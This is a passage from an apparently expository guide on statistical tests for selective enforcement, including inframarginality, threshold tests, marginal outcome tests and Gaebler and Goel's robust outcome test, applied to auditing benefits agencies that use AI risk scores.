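The hit rates differ because the mix of reviewed claims differs between the groups. Claims at 60% risk make up a third of those the agency reviews from group A and two-fifths of those from group B. Economists call a case that only just attracts scrutiny the marginal case. Here the marginal claim has a 20% risk in both groups, so comparing marginal claims would correctly show no double standard. But the hit rate averages over every reviewed claim, including those far above the threshold, which the agency would have reviewed under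 almost any standard. Average hit rates can therefore differ between groups even when the threshold is the same, a problem known as inframarginality.

Inframarginality can also hide a double standard. Suppose the agency reviews all of group B's claims with a 20% risk of violation but skips 500 of group A's 2,000 such claims. In total, it reviews 2,500 claims from group A and finds 900 violations. That rate of 36% is the same as group B's, so the outcome test would not detect the double standard.

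The error can be much larger than in these examples. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search every driver of either race whose chance is above 10% will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers.

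Comparing search rates as well doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical situations in which police search 71% of drivers from a red group and 64% from a blue group, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. The benchmark and outcome tests both suggest a lower threshold for red drivers. In one situation that is true, because police search red drivers above 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%. In the other, the blue drivers face the lower threshold, 25% against 30%, but their risks are more spread out, so police can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent. Simoiu and colleagues think such differences are quite ordinary. For example, innocent people who expect police to single them out may look as nervous as guilty ones. A benefits agency might have similar trouble with a group whose earnings records are patchy, since its honest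 and dishonest claims would look alike. (Later methods try to estimate the thresholds themselves, or set out when agreement between the two tests can be trusted.)

How much inframarginality matters depends on how different the marginal case is from the average one. If they were very different, officers who searched more drivers would be searching less suspicious ones, and would find contraband less often. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, compared highway patrol troopers in Texas and found no relation between how often troopers searched and how often their searches succeeded. This suggests that a marginal search there was about as productive as an average one, so comparing hit rates would not be far wrong. The result probably doesn't carry over to an agency that uses an AI system to rank claims by risk. If the ranking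 works at all, claims further down the list are less likely to contain a violation, so the marginal claim the agency scrutinises will be much less likely to contain one than the average claim it scrutinises.

### When people respond to enforcement

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) argues that inframarginality disappears if people adjust their behaviour to the chance of a search. Suppose police often search young men driving at night because many of them carry drugs. The young men respond by carrying drugs less often. If they stopped altogether, police would stop searching them, and carrying drugs would be worth the risk again. In the model, this continues until a search is equally likely to find drugs whatever type of driver the police choose.

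Let u be what a driver gains by carrying drugs if police don't search him, j what he loses if they do, and γ the probability of a search. His expected gain from carrying is

(1 − γ)u − γj,

which is zero when γ = u / (u + j). Types of driver with more to gain must therefore face more searches to keep them in check. Police, for their part, weigh the chance of finding drugs against the cost of a search, t, measured as a fraction of the value of a find. They have no reason to search one type of driver more or less when the chance of finding drugs equals t for every type. A prejudiced police force behaves as if searching a black driver cost it less, so t is lower for black drivers. Because all searched drivers of one race carry drugs with the same probability, the average and marginal hit rates coincide, and each group's hit rate is its threshold.

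Knowles and colleagues tested this on searches along Interstate 95 in Maryland, where the state police had settled a lawsuit over racial profiling and agreed to keep records. Black people made up about 18% of motorists on that road but 63% of the drivers in the 1,582 searches that police recorded between January 1995 and January 1999. The researchers reported that police found drugs in 34% of searches of black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The difference between black and white drivers was small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against black drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers, though the data included only 97 Hispanic drivers.

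In the model, police find contraband on black and white drivers equally often because they search black drivers more. Without the extra searches, black drivers would carry drugs more often. Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that if the rates were equal, police had no need to search so many more black drivers.

Even if the model is right, equal hit rates rule out only prejudice. Police may still be using race to predict who carries drugs, which economists call statistical discrimination. An innocent black driver is then more likely to be searched than an otherwise similar innocent white driver, and Knowles and colleagues accept that this is unfair. An AI system that added points for belonging to a group with more past violations could also pass the outcome test.

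There are good reasons to doubt the model. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that it requires drivers to know exactly how likely a search is. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that it also assumes that police can see every driver. If they see a driver only with probability m, then to deter him they must search him, when they do see him, with probability

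γ = u / [m(u + j)].

Suppose a driver has as much to gain as to lose, so that u = j. If police see everyone, searching half of such drivers is enough to deter them. If police see only three drivers in ten, the formula gives a search probability of 1.67, which is impossible, so such a driver will always carry drugs. Hit rates then depend partly on how many undeterred drivers each group contains, and the inframarginality problem returns. Dharmapala and Ross show that the Maryland figures for black men could fit prejudice against them, no prejudice or prejudice in their favour, depending on which drivers police can deter.

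The Maryland result also turned out to hold only for Interstate 95. The settlement had required the state police to record all their searches, and only about a third took place on that road. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, reproduced the original finding for Interstate 95 and then examined the whole state.

| Searches by Maryland State Police | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
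|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole state, 1995–99 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| Interstate 95 only, 1995–2006 | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| Other roads, 1995–2006 | 41% | 29% | 10% |

Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on the road that the lawsuit was about. If so, an auditor who studies only the office or programme that has already attracted complaints may be looking where the agency is most careful. The table also poses a problem for the model, which predicts the same hit rate for white drivers on every road unless searches are more burdensome for police on some roads or finds are worth more there. Sanga allows for both possibilities, and found that adjusting for location removed about a fifth of the gap between black and white drivers.

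Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the model with further evidence from Maryland. But even if the model described drug couriers well, it would be a poor guide to most benefit claimants. It grew out of research on tax evasion, and a habitual tax evader may well track how often people like him are audited. Someone who misreports a fluctuating wage by mistake isn't considering the chance of being caught. Claimants also cannot adjust to a risk score if the agency keeps secret how the score works. An auditor of such an agency should therefore assume that average and marginal hit rates differ.

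### The mortgage-default studies

The dispute over mortgage lending in Boston prompted a large-scale use of Becker's test. *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1996) studied nearly 220,000 home loans made between 1987 and 1989 and insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly served riskier borrowers. Among those who took out loans in 1987, 9.0% of black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted by early 1993. About 2 percentage points of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood. They reasoned that if lenders had demanded more of black applicants, the black applicants who got loans should have defaulted less often than white borrowers. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias.

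Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, replied that this confused the average borrower with the marginal one. If black applicants were riskier on average, those who got loans could default more often than white borrowers whether lenders held them to the same standard, a stricter one or a laxer one. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, gives an invented example. When lenders apply one standard to everyone, minority borrowers with insured loans have an average credit score of 32, and white borrowers average 47. When lenders raise the standard for minority applicants, the minority average rises to 45. The discrimination has made minority borrowers less risky on average, but they are still riskier than white borrowers.

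Berkovec and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics because they knew that simple averages could mislead, but a complete adjustment would make the test useless. In the running example, reviews of claims at 60% risk find violations in 60% of cases from both groups, whether the agency is fair or unfair. An auditor who compares only cases of equal risk will therefore find equal hit rates and can't infer the threshold from them. Galster points out that the test therefore relies on factors the researcher has left out, but the more the researcher leaves out, the harder it is to attribute the remaining gap to discrimination.

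Some of those factors may be invisible to the lender as well. In *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, Yinger gives the example of relatives who would help a borrower through a bad month. If fewer black borrowers have such relatives, they may default more often even when lenders have held them to a stricter standard. Leaving out a real difference in risk therefore makes a comparison of refusals exaggerate discrimination and a comparison of defaults conceal it. Berkovec and colleagues, who had no credit histories, estimated that this inflated the effect of being black on default by as much as 40%, though not by enough to account for the whole effect.

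Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, agreed with the critics but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had acknowledged many of the same weaknesses. The default figures could arise with or without discrimination, so they don't undermine the Boston study.

### When the examiner produces the result

Another of Yinger's objections matters more for government agencies. The "defaults" in these studies were mostly foreclosures, which are a lender's decision to take the house. A lender who gives white borrowers time to catch up but quickly forecloses on black borrowers will record more defaults among black borrowers. These extra defaults can hide a stricter standard the lender applied to black borrowers when it made the loans. Yinger had only anecdotal evidence that lenders did this, but the possibility is enough to make the comparison unreliable.

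A tax or benefits agency has even more control over its results, because its own examiners decide what counts as a violation. Let h be the share of a group's reviewed cases that really contain a violation, d the share of those violations that examiners detect, and f the share of blameless cases that they record as violations anyway. The hit rate in the agency's files is then

recorded hit rate = d · h + f · (1 − h).

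The outcome test is meant to detect differences in h. If d or f also differs between the groups, how the agency treats people after selecting them can hide how it selected them.

The depth of examination affects d. The unfair agency's true hit rates are 60% for group A and 36% for group B. Suppose it sends group A's claimants a short letter that uncovers only half the violations, but visits group B's claimants at home and uncovers all of them. Its files will show hit rates of 30% for group A and 36% for group B, and the test will wrongly suggest that group A is under stricter scrutiny.

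Vague rules raise f. A benefits examiner may have to decide whether two people who share a flat are a couple, and a grants examiner whether an invoice is detailed enough. If the examiner resolves every doubt against one group, that group's hit rate goes up. Any single finding would be hard to prove wrong, because the rule allowed either answer.

Unanswered letters can also raise f. Some people don't reply to an agency because they have moved, are ill or cannot read the language well, and many agencies treat a missing reply as a failure to prove entitlement. Of the 5,000 group B claimants whom the unfair agency reviews, 3,200 have done nothing wrong. If 1,200 of those don't reply and the agency records them as violators, it will report 3,000 violations in 5,000 reviews. That is 60%, the same as for group A, so comparing the rates will no longer reveal the double standard.

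An AI system can produce such a distortion without anyone intending it. Examiners who see a high risk score may keep searching the file until they find something, but may only skim a file with a low score. If the system overstates the risk in one group, examiners will find more in that group because they search harder, and their findings will seem to confirm the scores.

All of these practices raise the hit rate of the group that the agency treats more harshly. An equal or higher hit rate for that group is therefore weak evidence that the agency is treating it fairly. A lower hit rate is stronger evidence of selective enforcement if the agency examined the group at least as thoroughly as everyone else. But if the agency sent the group thousands of cursory letters and visited everyone else, the lower rate may only reflect the shallower checks.

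Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that the examiner cannot easily manipulate. Contraband works well because an officer who finds no drugs in a car cannot record a find without lying or planting some. But a longer search finds more, and someone has to decide how much counts. Knowles and colleagues counted any amount of the main illegal drugs. The few Hispanic drivers who had drugs seemed to carry much larger quantities than other drivers, though there were too few of them to be sure. If police were mainly looking for large quantities, the low hit rate for Hispanic drivers would be weaker evidence of prejudice.

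For a benefits agency, the nearest equivalent to contraband is a discrepancy that somebody outside the agency recorded, such as wages that appear in an employer's payroll but not on the claim. The auditor would need to check such records for every reviewed claim, because otherwise the agency could still choose whose payroll to look up. (Having a second examiner repeat a sample of reviews without knowing the claimant's group would test the agency's own findings more directly.)

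Findings upheld on appeal are also harder for an agency to skew, if the tribunal is independent and looks at the evidence afresh. But only some people appeal, and a claimant who couldn't answer the agency's first letter is unlikely to manage a hearing. An auditor should count cases with unanswered letters separately, and shouldn't treat a finding as upheld merely because nobody challenged it.

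## Tests that recover the standard applied to each group

A group's scrutiny rate and hit rate both depend on the agency's threshold and the spread of risk within the group, neither of which the auditor can see. Researchers have tried to separate the threshold from the spread of risk by estimating both at once, by comparing officials with one another, and by finding the cases that only just attracted scrutiny. A simpler method combines the benchmark and outcome tests and needs only each group's scrutiny rate and hit rate.

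### Estimating thresholds and risk together

Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test. They assume that an officer who stops a driver sees some probability p that the driver is carrying contraband, searches if p is at least a threshold t, and then finds contraband with probability p. The auditor sees only how many drivers of each race each police department stopped, searched and found with contraband. A computer looks for the distributions of p and values of t that would best reproduce those counts.

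For drivers of race r in department d, Simoiu and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each curve is set by its mean, φ_rd, and a second number, λ_rd, which is larger when drivers are more alike. The threshold t_rd is a third unknown for each race in each department, but the auditor observes only two figures, the search rate and the hit rate.

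Those two figures alone don't determine the threshold. In the running example, the fair agency reviews 50% of group B's claims and finds violations in 36% of those. A threshold of 10% fits these figures, but so would a threshold of 35% if every reviewed claim had a 36% risk of violation and every other claim had a 30% risk.

Simoiu and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that races differ in the same way everywhere:

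log [φ_rd / (1 − φ_rd)] = φ_r + φ_d

log λ_rd = λ_r + λ_d.

The method assumes that if the odds of carrying contraband are 20% higher for stopped black drivers than for stopped white drivers in one department, they are 20% higher in every department. With four races and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. The method also starts from loose prior guesses about the unknowns, and these guesses matter most in departments with few stops.

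Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated thresholds suggest that police held Asian drivers to nearly the same standard as white drivers, but searched black drivers on about half as much suspicion. The estimate for black drivers is rather uncertain, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%, but even the top of that range is below the threshold for white drivers. Hit rates alone would instead suggest bias against Asian drivers and only slight bias against black drivers.

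The outcome test and the threshold test can disagree, as they did in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. Under the outcome test, these rates would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave a lower search threshold for black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggests bias against black drivers. The results differed because the threshold test's estimates included a few black drivers who were very obviously carrying something. This estimate has some independent support, since stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband.

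*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among state patrols. In the states with enough data, searches found contraband on 28% of both black and white drivers searched, and on 22% of Hispanic drivers searched. The estimated thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, so the threshold test suggested a double standard against black drivers that the hit rates did not show.

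To check their results, Simoiu and colleagues repeated the analysis by year, time of day, age and sex, and black and Hispanic drivers always had lower thresholds than white drivers. They also replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season, and found only small differences, as they had hoped. But the levels of the thresholds were less stable than their order. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the white threshold rose from 15% to 40% and the Hispanic one from 6% to 21%. A stricter standard should raise the thresholds somewhat, but an auditor should be wary of quoting any one of these figures as the standard that police applied. The police records also didn't show what officers suspected. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in one group, the test could indicate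 a double standard where there is none.

The results also depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. In their faster version of the test, Pierson and colleagues replaced the beta distribution with another family of curves and analysed 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York. The thresholds from the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, and both indicated discrimination against black and Hispanic people. The correlation is reassuring about which thresholds are higher, but less so about how high they are, because doubling every threshold in one version would not change it. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, still object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. Their criticism carries some weight because Goel helped to develop the threshold test.

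The problem is worse for an auditor with only two groups to compare. With D offices, the model then has 4D + 2 unknowns but only 4D observed rates, so the estimates depend partly on prior guesses however many offices there are.

### Comparing officers of different races

*An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Anwar and Fang, 2006) avoids estimating risk by comparing officers of different races. Some officers search more readily than others for innocent reasons, such as having more time. If officers are unprejudiced, those who search more readily should do so whatever the driver's race.

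Suppose white officers search 5% of white drivers and 9% of black drivers, while black officers search 7% of white drivers and 6% of black drivers. White officers search white drivers less often than black officers do, but search black drivers more often. Both differences cannot arise just because one group of officers is more willing to search in general, so if all the officers meet similar drivers, at least one group has a double standard. The same reasoning applies to hit rates, which should be lower for the officers who search more readily.

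The test can't show which officers are prejudiced. As Simoiu and colleagues point out, it also fails to detect discrimination if officers of different races are similarly biased. Anwar and Fang applied it to state troopers in Florida and could not reject the hypothesis that troopers of different races were equally prejudiced or unprejudiced. That result would fit either a fair force or one in which everyone held black drivers to the same stricter standard.

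An auditor could compare two AI systems in the same way, by checking whether one is stricter than the other with group B but more lenient with group A. However, two systems built from the same lopsided records will probably share a bias, which the comparison would miss.

### Finding the marginal case

The outcome test would work if the auditor could identify the marginal cases and compare only those. This is possible when an agency assigns cases to officials more or less at random and some officials examine more cases than others. The officials then receive the same mix of cases on average, so the extra cases the more active ones examine must be the kind their colleagues thought not quite worth examining.

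Suppose the benefits agency randomly assigns its claims to two caseworkers, neither of whom treats the groups differently. One reviews only claims above 30% risk, and the other reviews all claims above 10%.

| Share of all claims received | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less active caseworker reviews | 10% | 20% |
| Less active caseworker finds a violation in | 6% | 12% |
| More active caseworker reviews | 30% | 50% |
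| More active caseworker finds a violation in | 10% | 18% |

Let s be the share of claims that a caseworker reviews and v the share in which that caseworker finds a violation. The hit rate among the extra claims is then

marginal hit rate = (v₂ − v₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

This is 4/20 for group A and 6/30 for group B. Both equal 20%, so the test correctly shows no double standard, even though the more active caseworker's ordinary hit rates differ (33.3% and 36%).

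The calculation assumes that assignment is effectively random, that the more active caseworker reviews everything the other would have reviewed, and that both are equally good at finding violations. If the more active caseworker is careless, the violations they miss will make the marginal claims look less risky than they are.

The best-known applications concern bail, because courts often assign defendants to whichever judge is on duty. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used this method in Miami and Philadelphia. Among released defendants whom judges had nearly detained, white defendants were more likely to be rearrested than black defendants. Judges had therefore released white defendants at risk levels where they would have detained black defendants. The bias was greater among inexperienced and part-time judges, and there was some evidence that it arose because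 judges overestimated how dangerous black defendants were.

Such beliefs can outlast the people who first held them. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model in which evaluators learn partly from the reports of earlier evaluators, who may have been biased. An AI system that learns from old case files similarly relies on earlier judgements that may have been biased.

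In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used random assignment to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group. A judge who released everyone would reveal these averages, but no judge does that, so they extrapolated from the most lenient judges. They then used the estimates to correct the comparison of release rates. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City reflected unequal treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct.

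Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that comparing marginal outcomes can mislead if officials care about anything besides the outcome the researcher measures. Suppose caseworkers apply a threshold of 10% to large claims and 30% to small ones, without considering the claimant's group. Group B will still have a lower marginal hit rate than group A if most of group B's claims are large and most of group A's are small.

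Hull (2021) replied in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* that the test can still rule out accurate prediction as the sole basis for decisions. Officials who predicted outcomes accurately and cared about nothing else would produce equal marginal hit rates, so unequal rates mean that prejudice, mistaken beliefs or some other consideration is affecting decisions. This seems right, but the other consideration may be legitimate, which matters a great deal to an agency accused of selective enforcement. An auditor who finds unequal rates should therefore ask what else the officials were weighing and whether they were entitled to weigh it. If they were weighing the amount of money at stake, the auditor can repeat the test using the sum recovered instead of whether a violation was found.

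### Requiring both simple tests to agree

Most outsiders don't have records of individual officials' decisions, let alone random assignment. Gaebler and Goel offer them a method called the robust outcome test. It indicates a double standard against group B only if the agency scrutinises group B more often than group A and finds violations in a smaller share of the group B cases it scrutinises. If both differences run the other way, it indicates a double standard against group A. If only one does, the result is inconclusive.

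Put in terms of enforcement, their main result is that if

Pr(D = 1 | G = B) > Pr(D = 1 | G = A)

and

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B) < Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A),

then t_B < t_A, provided that the two risk distributions satisfy a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property.

To state the condition, let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the shares of each group's cases that have risk r. (For continuous risk, these are densities.) The ratio

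f_B(r) / f_A(r)

must either never fall or never rise as r increases. Put another way, as the auditor moves up the risk scale, group B must make up a steadily larger share of the cases at each level, or a steadily smaller one. In the running example, group B makes up 42% of the claims at 5% risk, 60% of those at 20% and 67% of those at 60%, so the condition holds. It would fail if group B's share rose and then fell.

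If group B's share of cases rises with risk, then for any risk threshold, the share of cases above it is at least as large in group B as in group A. Group B's cases above the threshold are also at least as risky on average as group A's. The proof in Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* relies only on these two facts.

Suppose that the agency scrutinises group B more often and with less success, but that group B's threshold is the same as group A's or higher. There are two possibilities:

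- Group A is the riskier group. At group B's threshold, group A would have at least as large a share of cases above the line. Group A's own threshold is no higher, so it can only bring in more of them. The agency would then scrutinise group A at least as often as group B, which contradicts the scrutiny rates.
- Group B is the riskier group. At group A's threshold, group B's cases above the line would be at least as risky on average. Group B's own threshold is no lower, so it can only raise that average. Group B's hit rate would then be at least as high as group A's, which contradicts the hit rates.

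Each possibility contradicts one of the two observed differences, so group B's threshold must be lower, and the auditor can conclude this without knowing which group is riskier. An auditor who knew that group B was riskier could rely on its lower hit rate alone, because the second half of the proof doesn't use the scrutiny rates.

Real officials don't apply a threshold perfectly, and the result doesn't require them to. Gaebler and Goel extend it to officials who become gradually more likely to act as risk rises, for example according to

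Pr(D = 1 | R = r, G = g) = 1 / (1 + exp[λ(t_g − r)]).

Here t_g is the risk at which an official is as likely to act as not, and λ measures how sharply officials respond to risk, which must be about the same for both groups. The extended result also covers outcomes measured in money, which would suit a tax office that cares about how much each audit recovers.

### What the combined test finds in the running example

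At the fair agency, group B has the higher scrutiny rate (50% against 30%) but also the higher hit rate (36% against 33.3%), so the result is inconclusive.

At the unfair agency, group B has the higher scrutiny rate (50% against 10%) and the lower hit rate (36% against 60%). Both differences correctly indicate a lower threshold for group B.

The test can also detect a milder double standard. Suppose the fair agency starts reviewing 1,000 of the 5,000 group B claims that have a 5% risk, but still reviews no group A claims at that risk. It now reviews 6,000 group B claims and finds 1,850 violations, so group B's hit rate falls to 30.8%, below group A's 33.3%. With this many reviews, the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

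If the agency reviewed only 300 of those low-risk claims, however, group B's hit rate would be 34.2%, still above group A's, so comparing hit rates would not reveal the tilt. The agency could review about 470 such claims before group B's hit rate fell below group A's. Comparing marginal hit rates is more sensitive. If the more active of the two caseworkers described above added low-risk group B claims at the same rate, the marginal hit rate would be 18.6% for group B and 20% for group A. An auditor would need a very large number of cases to distinguish those figures, but the difference is in the direction the tilt would produce.

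Bias against the less risky group can go much further undetected. Suppose the agency instead targets group A by reviewing its 5% claims while leaving group B's alone. Group A's hit rate was already lower than group B's, but the test detects bias only if group A also has the higher scrutiny rate. The agency would have to review more than 2,000 of group A's low-risk claims to reach that point. An inconclusive result is therefore poor evidence of fairness when one group is much riskier than the other.

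### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to searches that California police made in 2022, using records that state law requires officers to keep of each stop. They started with more than 4.5 million stops by 536 agencies. They left out stops connected with schools, stops where the officer knew of an arrest warrant or that the person was on probation or parole, and consensual encounters, which agencies record inconsistently. They also dropped agencies with fewer than 1,000 stops of black, Hispanic or white people. This left about 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

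For each agency, Gaebler and Goel compared how often officers searched people from each group after stopping them and how often those searches found contraband. This test indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test instead suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than black people, which they consider implausible given earlier research.

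Some of the findings for individual agencies could be due to chance. If an agency stopped 1,000 people from one group and searched 5% of them, its hit rate for that group would be based on only 50 searches. But chance is unlikely to produce findings in one direction for 33 agencies and in the other for almost none, so the statewide pattern is stronger evidence than the result for any one small agency.

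The researchers could not check the monotone condition in these data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched. They checked it instead in four other sets of records: applications to an online lender, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial in Florida, police stops in New York, and law students' bar exam results. In each set they estimated everyone's risk and looked at how the racial mix changed from the lowest tenth of risks to the highest. Each group's share rose or fell fairly steadily, though not perfectly. These checks are useful but indirect, because the lender knew who had defaulted only among people it had lent to, and police knew who had a weapon only among people they had frisked. The risk estimates for everyone else are extrapolations.

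Gaebler and Goel then simulated decisions using those four estimated distributions, varying each group's threshold across the whole range, and checked the result of each test. The combined test was almost always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal, and when it did indicate discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured. The combined test was least useful for the law students, where average risk differed most between groups and the test was inconclusive in many cases where the thresholds differed.

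The earlier North Carolina data give a sense of how often the combined test might be conclusive. The benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and against white drivers in one, and they disagreed in the other 42. Raleigh was one of those 42, so the combined test could not have confirmed the lower threshold for black drivers that Simoiu and colleagues estimated there.

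### How a fair agency can fail

The combined test can wrongly indicate bias at a fair agency when the monotone condition fails. Suppose an agency has the same number of claims from each group and applies a 10% risk threshold to everyone. In group A, 10% of claims have a risk of 75%, and in group B, 20% of claims have a risk of 50%. All other claims have a risk of 1%.

The agency reviews 10% of group A's claims and finds violations in 75% of them. It reviews 20% of group B's claims and finds violations in 50%. Because group B has the higher scrutiny rate and the lower hit rate, the test indicates a double standard, although none exists.

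Group B's share of the claims rises and then falls here, from 47% at 1% risk to 100% at 50% and 0% at 75%. The agency can identify a few group A claims as very likely violations, but has only a vaguer suspicion about a larger number of group B claims. Putting a few claims from the missing group at each of the two higher risk levels would not solve the problem, because group B's share would still rise and then fall.

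Gaebler and Goel (2024) give a less extreme example in a preprint of the same paper. A lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test would wrongly indicate that the lender held the second group to a higher standard. The results differ because the lender can more easily tell good borrowers from bad ones in the second group, so its members' risks are more spread out.

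The test can even wrongly indicate that an agency discriminates against the group it favours. This would happen with Simoiu and colleagues' hypothetical red and blue drivers, because the two groups' risks were distributed so differently that the condition failed.

A benefits agency runs this risk if its earnings records are incomplete mainly for group B. The combined test may then indicate a lower threshold for group B even though the agency has applied the same one to everyone. The agency would still be burdening many honest people in group B, but it should respond by improving its records, not by raising group B's threshold.

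An agency can also hide discrimination by deliberately ignoring useful information about a group. Gaebler and Goel suggest that when risk is much harder to judge in one group, an auditor might ask whether decision-makers are doing this, as lenders did with redlining. The auditor could then ask what other information about group B was available and why the agency did not use it.

As with the outcome test, examiners can distort the result by treating group B more harshly. In this test, the higher hit rate they record for group B could turn a finding of discrimination into an inconclusive result. The test also does not measure how far apart the thresholds are. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps in the two rates indicate greater discrimination, but they have not proved it.

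### When one model replaces many officers

The combined test works the same way whether the agency relies on people, software or both, because it uses only data on whom the agency scrutinised and what the agency found. It can reveal a double standard hidden in the software, such as a single cut-off applied to scores that exaggerate group B's risk. The test cannot show whether the software or the officials caused the double standard.

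Methods that compare stricter and more lenient decision-makers are harder to apply to AI. A court may have dozens of judges, but a national benefits agency may use a single model with a single cut-off. An auditor then needs some other source of variation.

An agency may run two versions of its model at the same time and assign claims to them at random, for example while testing an update. If the new version flags more claims, the auditor can calculate the marginal hit rate as if the versions were two caseworkers. This calculation assumes that the new version flags every claim the old one would have flagged, so the result can be badly wrong if the two versions rank claims differently. The auditor can check the assumption by running both versions on the same claims.

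If the agency randomly assigns flagged claims to its investigators, the auditor can compare investigators who pursue many of them with investigators who pursue few. This can reveal a double standard in how investigators handle flagged claims, but not one in how the model chose which claims to flag, since every investigator receives claims from the same model.

Changing the cut-off tests the model more directly. Suppose the agency normally reviews claims that score at least 70 points, and lowers the cut-off to 65 for a tenth of all claims, chosen by lottery. The extra reviews cover claims just below the usual cut-off. If they find violations in 20% of group A's extra claims and 10% of group B's, then similar scores correspond to a much lower risk in group B, and the agency's single cut-off conceals a double standard. The same model scores every claim, so a lower cut-off adds claims without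 removing any. (If the agency has kept its scores, an auditor can make a similar comparison among claims just above the usual cut-off without changing anything.)

Such a trial provides no evidence about claims that score 20 or 30 points. Those claims may contain violations that the model has never learned to recognise, and the agency can find out only by reviewing some of them regardless of score.

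## Random samples and the number of cases an audit needs

The selective labels problem affects the evaluation of an AI system as well as its training. As D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out, the data for evaluating a new system come from the very decision process that people hope to improve. The agency's files show

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g),

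the violation rate among a group's examined cases. The auditor also needs Pr(Y = 1 | G = g), the rate across the whole group, and the files can't supply it.

In the running example, group A has 1,350 of the 3,400 violations, or 40%. The unfair agency finds 600 violations in group A and 1,800 in group B, so group A accounts for only 25% of the violations in the agency's files. If the agency assigned next year's examiners in proportion to those files, it would send too many to group B. They would find still more violations there, which would skew the following year's files further.

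### How past enforcement steers future enforcement

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run result of such a loop. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second, the police eventually send every patrol to the second. When the chances are equal, the split of patrols between the districts settles at a level that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start.

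The researchers also simulated patrols in the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, 57% of patrols should have gone to the first neighbourhood, but in the simulation all of them ended up there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

They corrected for this by discounting discoveries in heavily patrolled places. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The simulated patrols then settled close to the correct shares. But discounting cannot correct the figures for a district that police never visit, because there are no discoveries to adjust.

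The urn runs away because it records discoveries but not patrols that found nothing. A benefits model trained on every review, including those that find no violation, can avoid that mistake. But it still has no data on the kinds of claim the agency never reviews. At the unfair agency, the model would have no examples of group A claims at 20% risk, so it could not learn of the 400 violations among them.

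### A lottery over the whole pool

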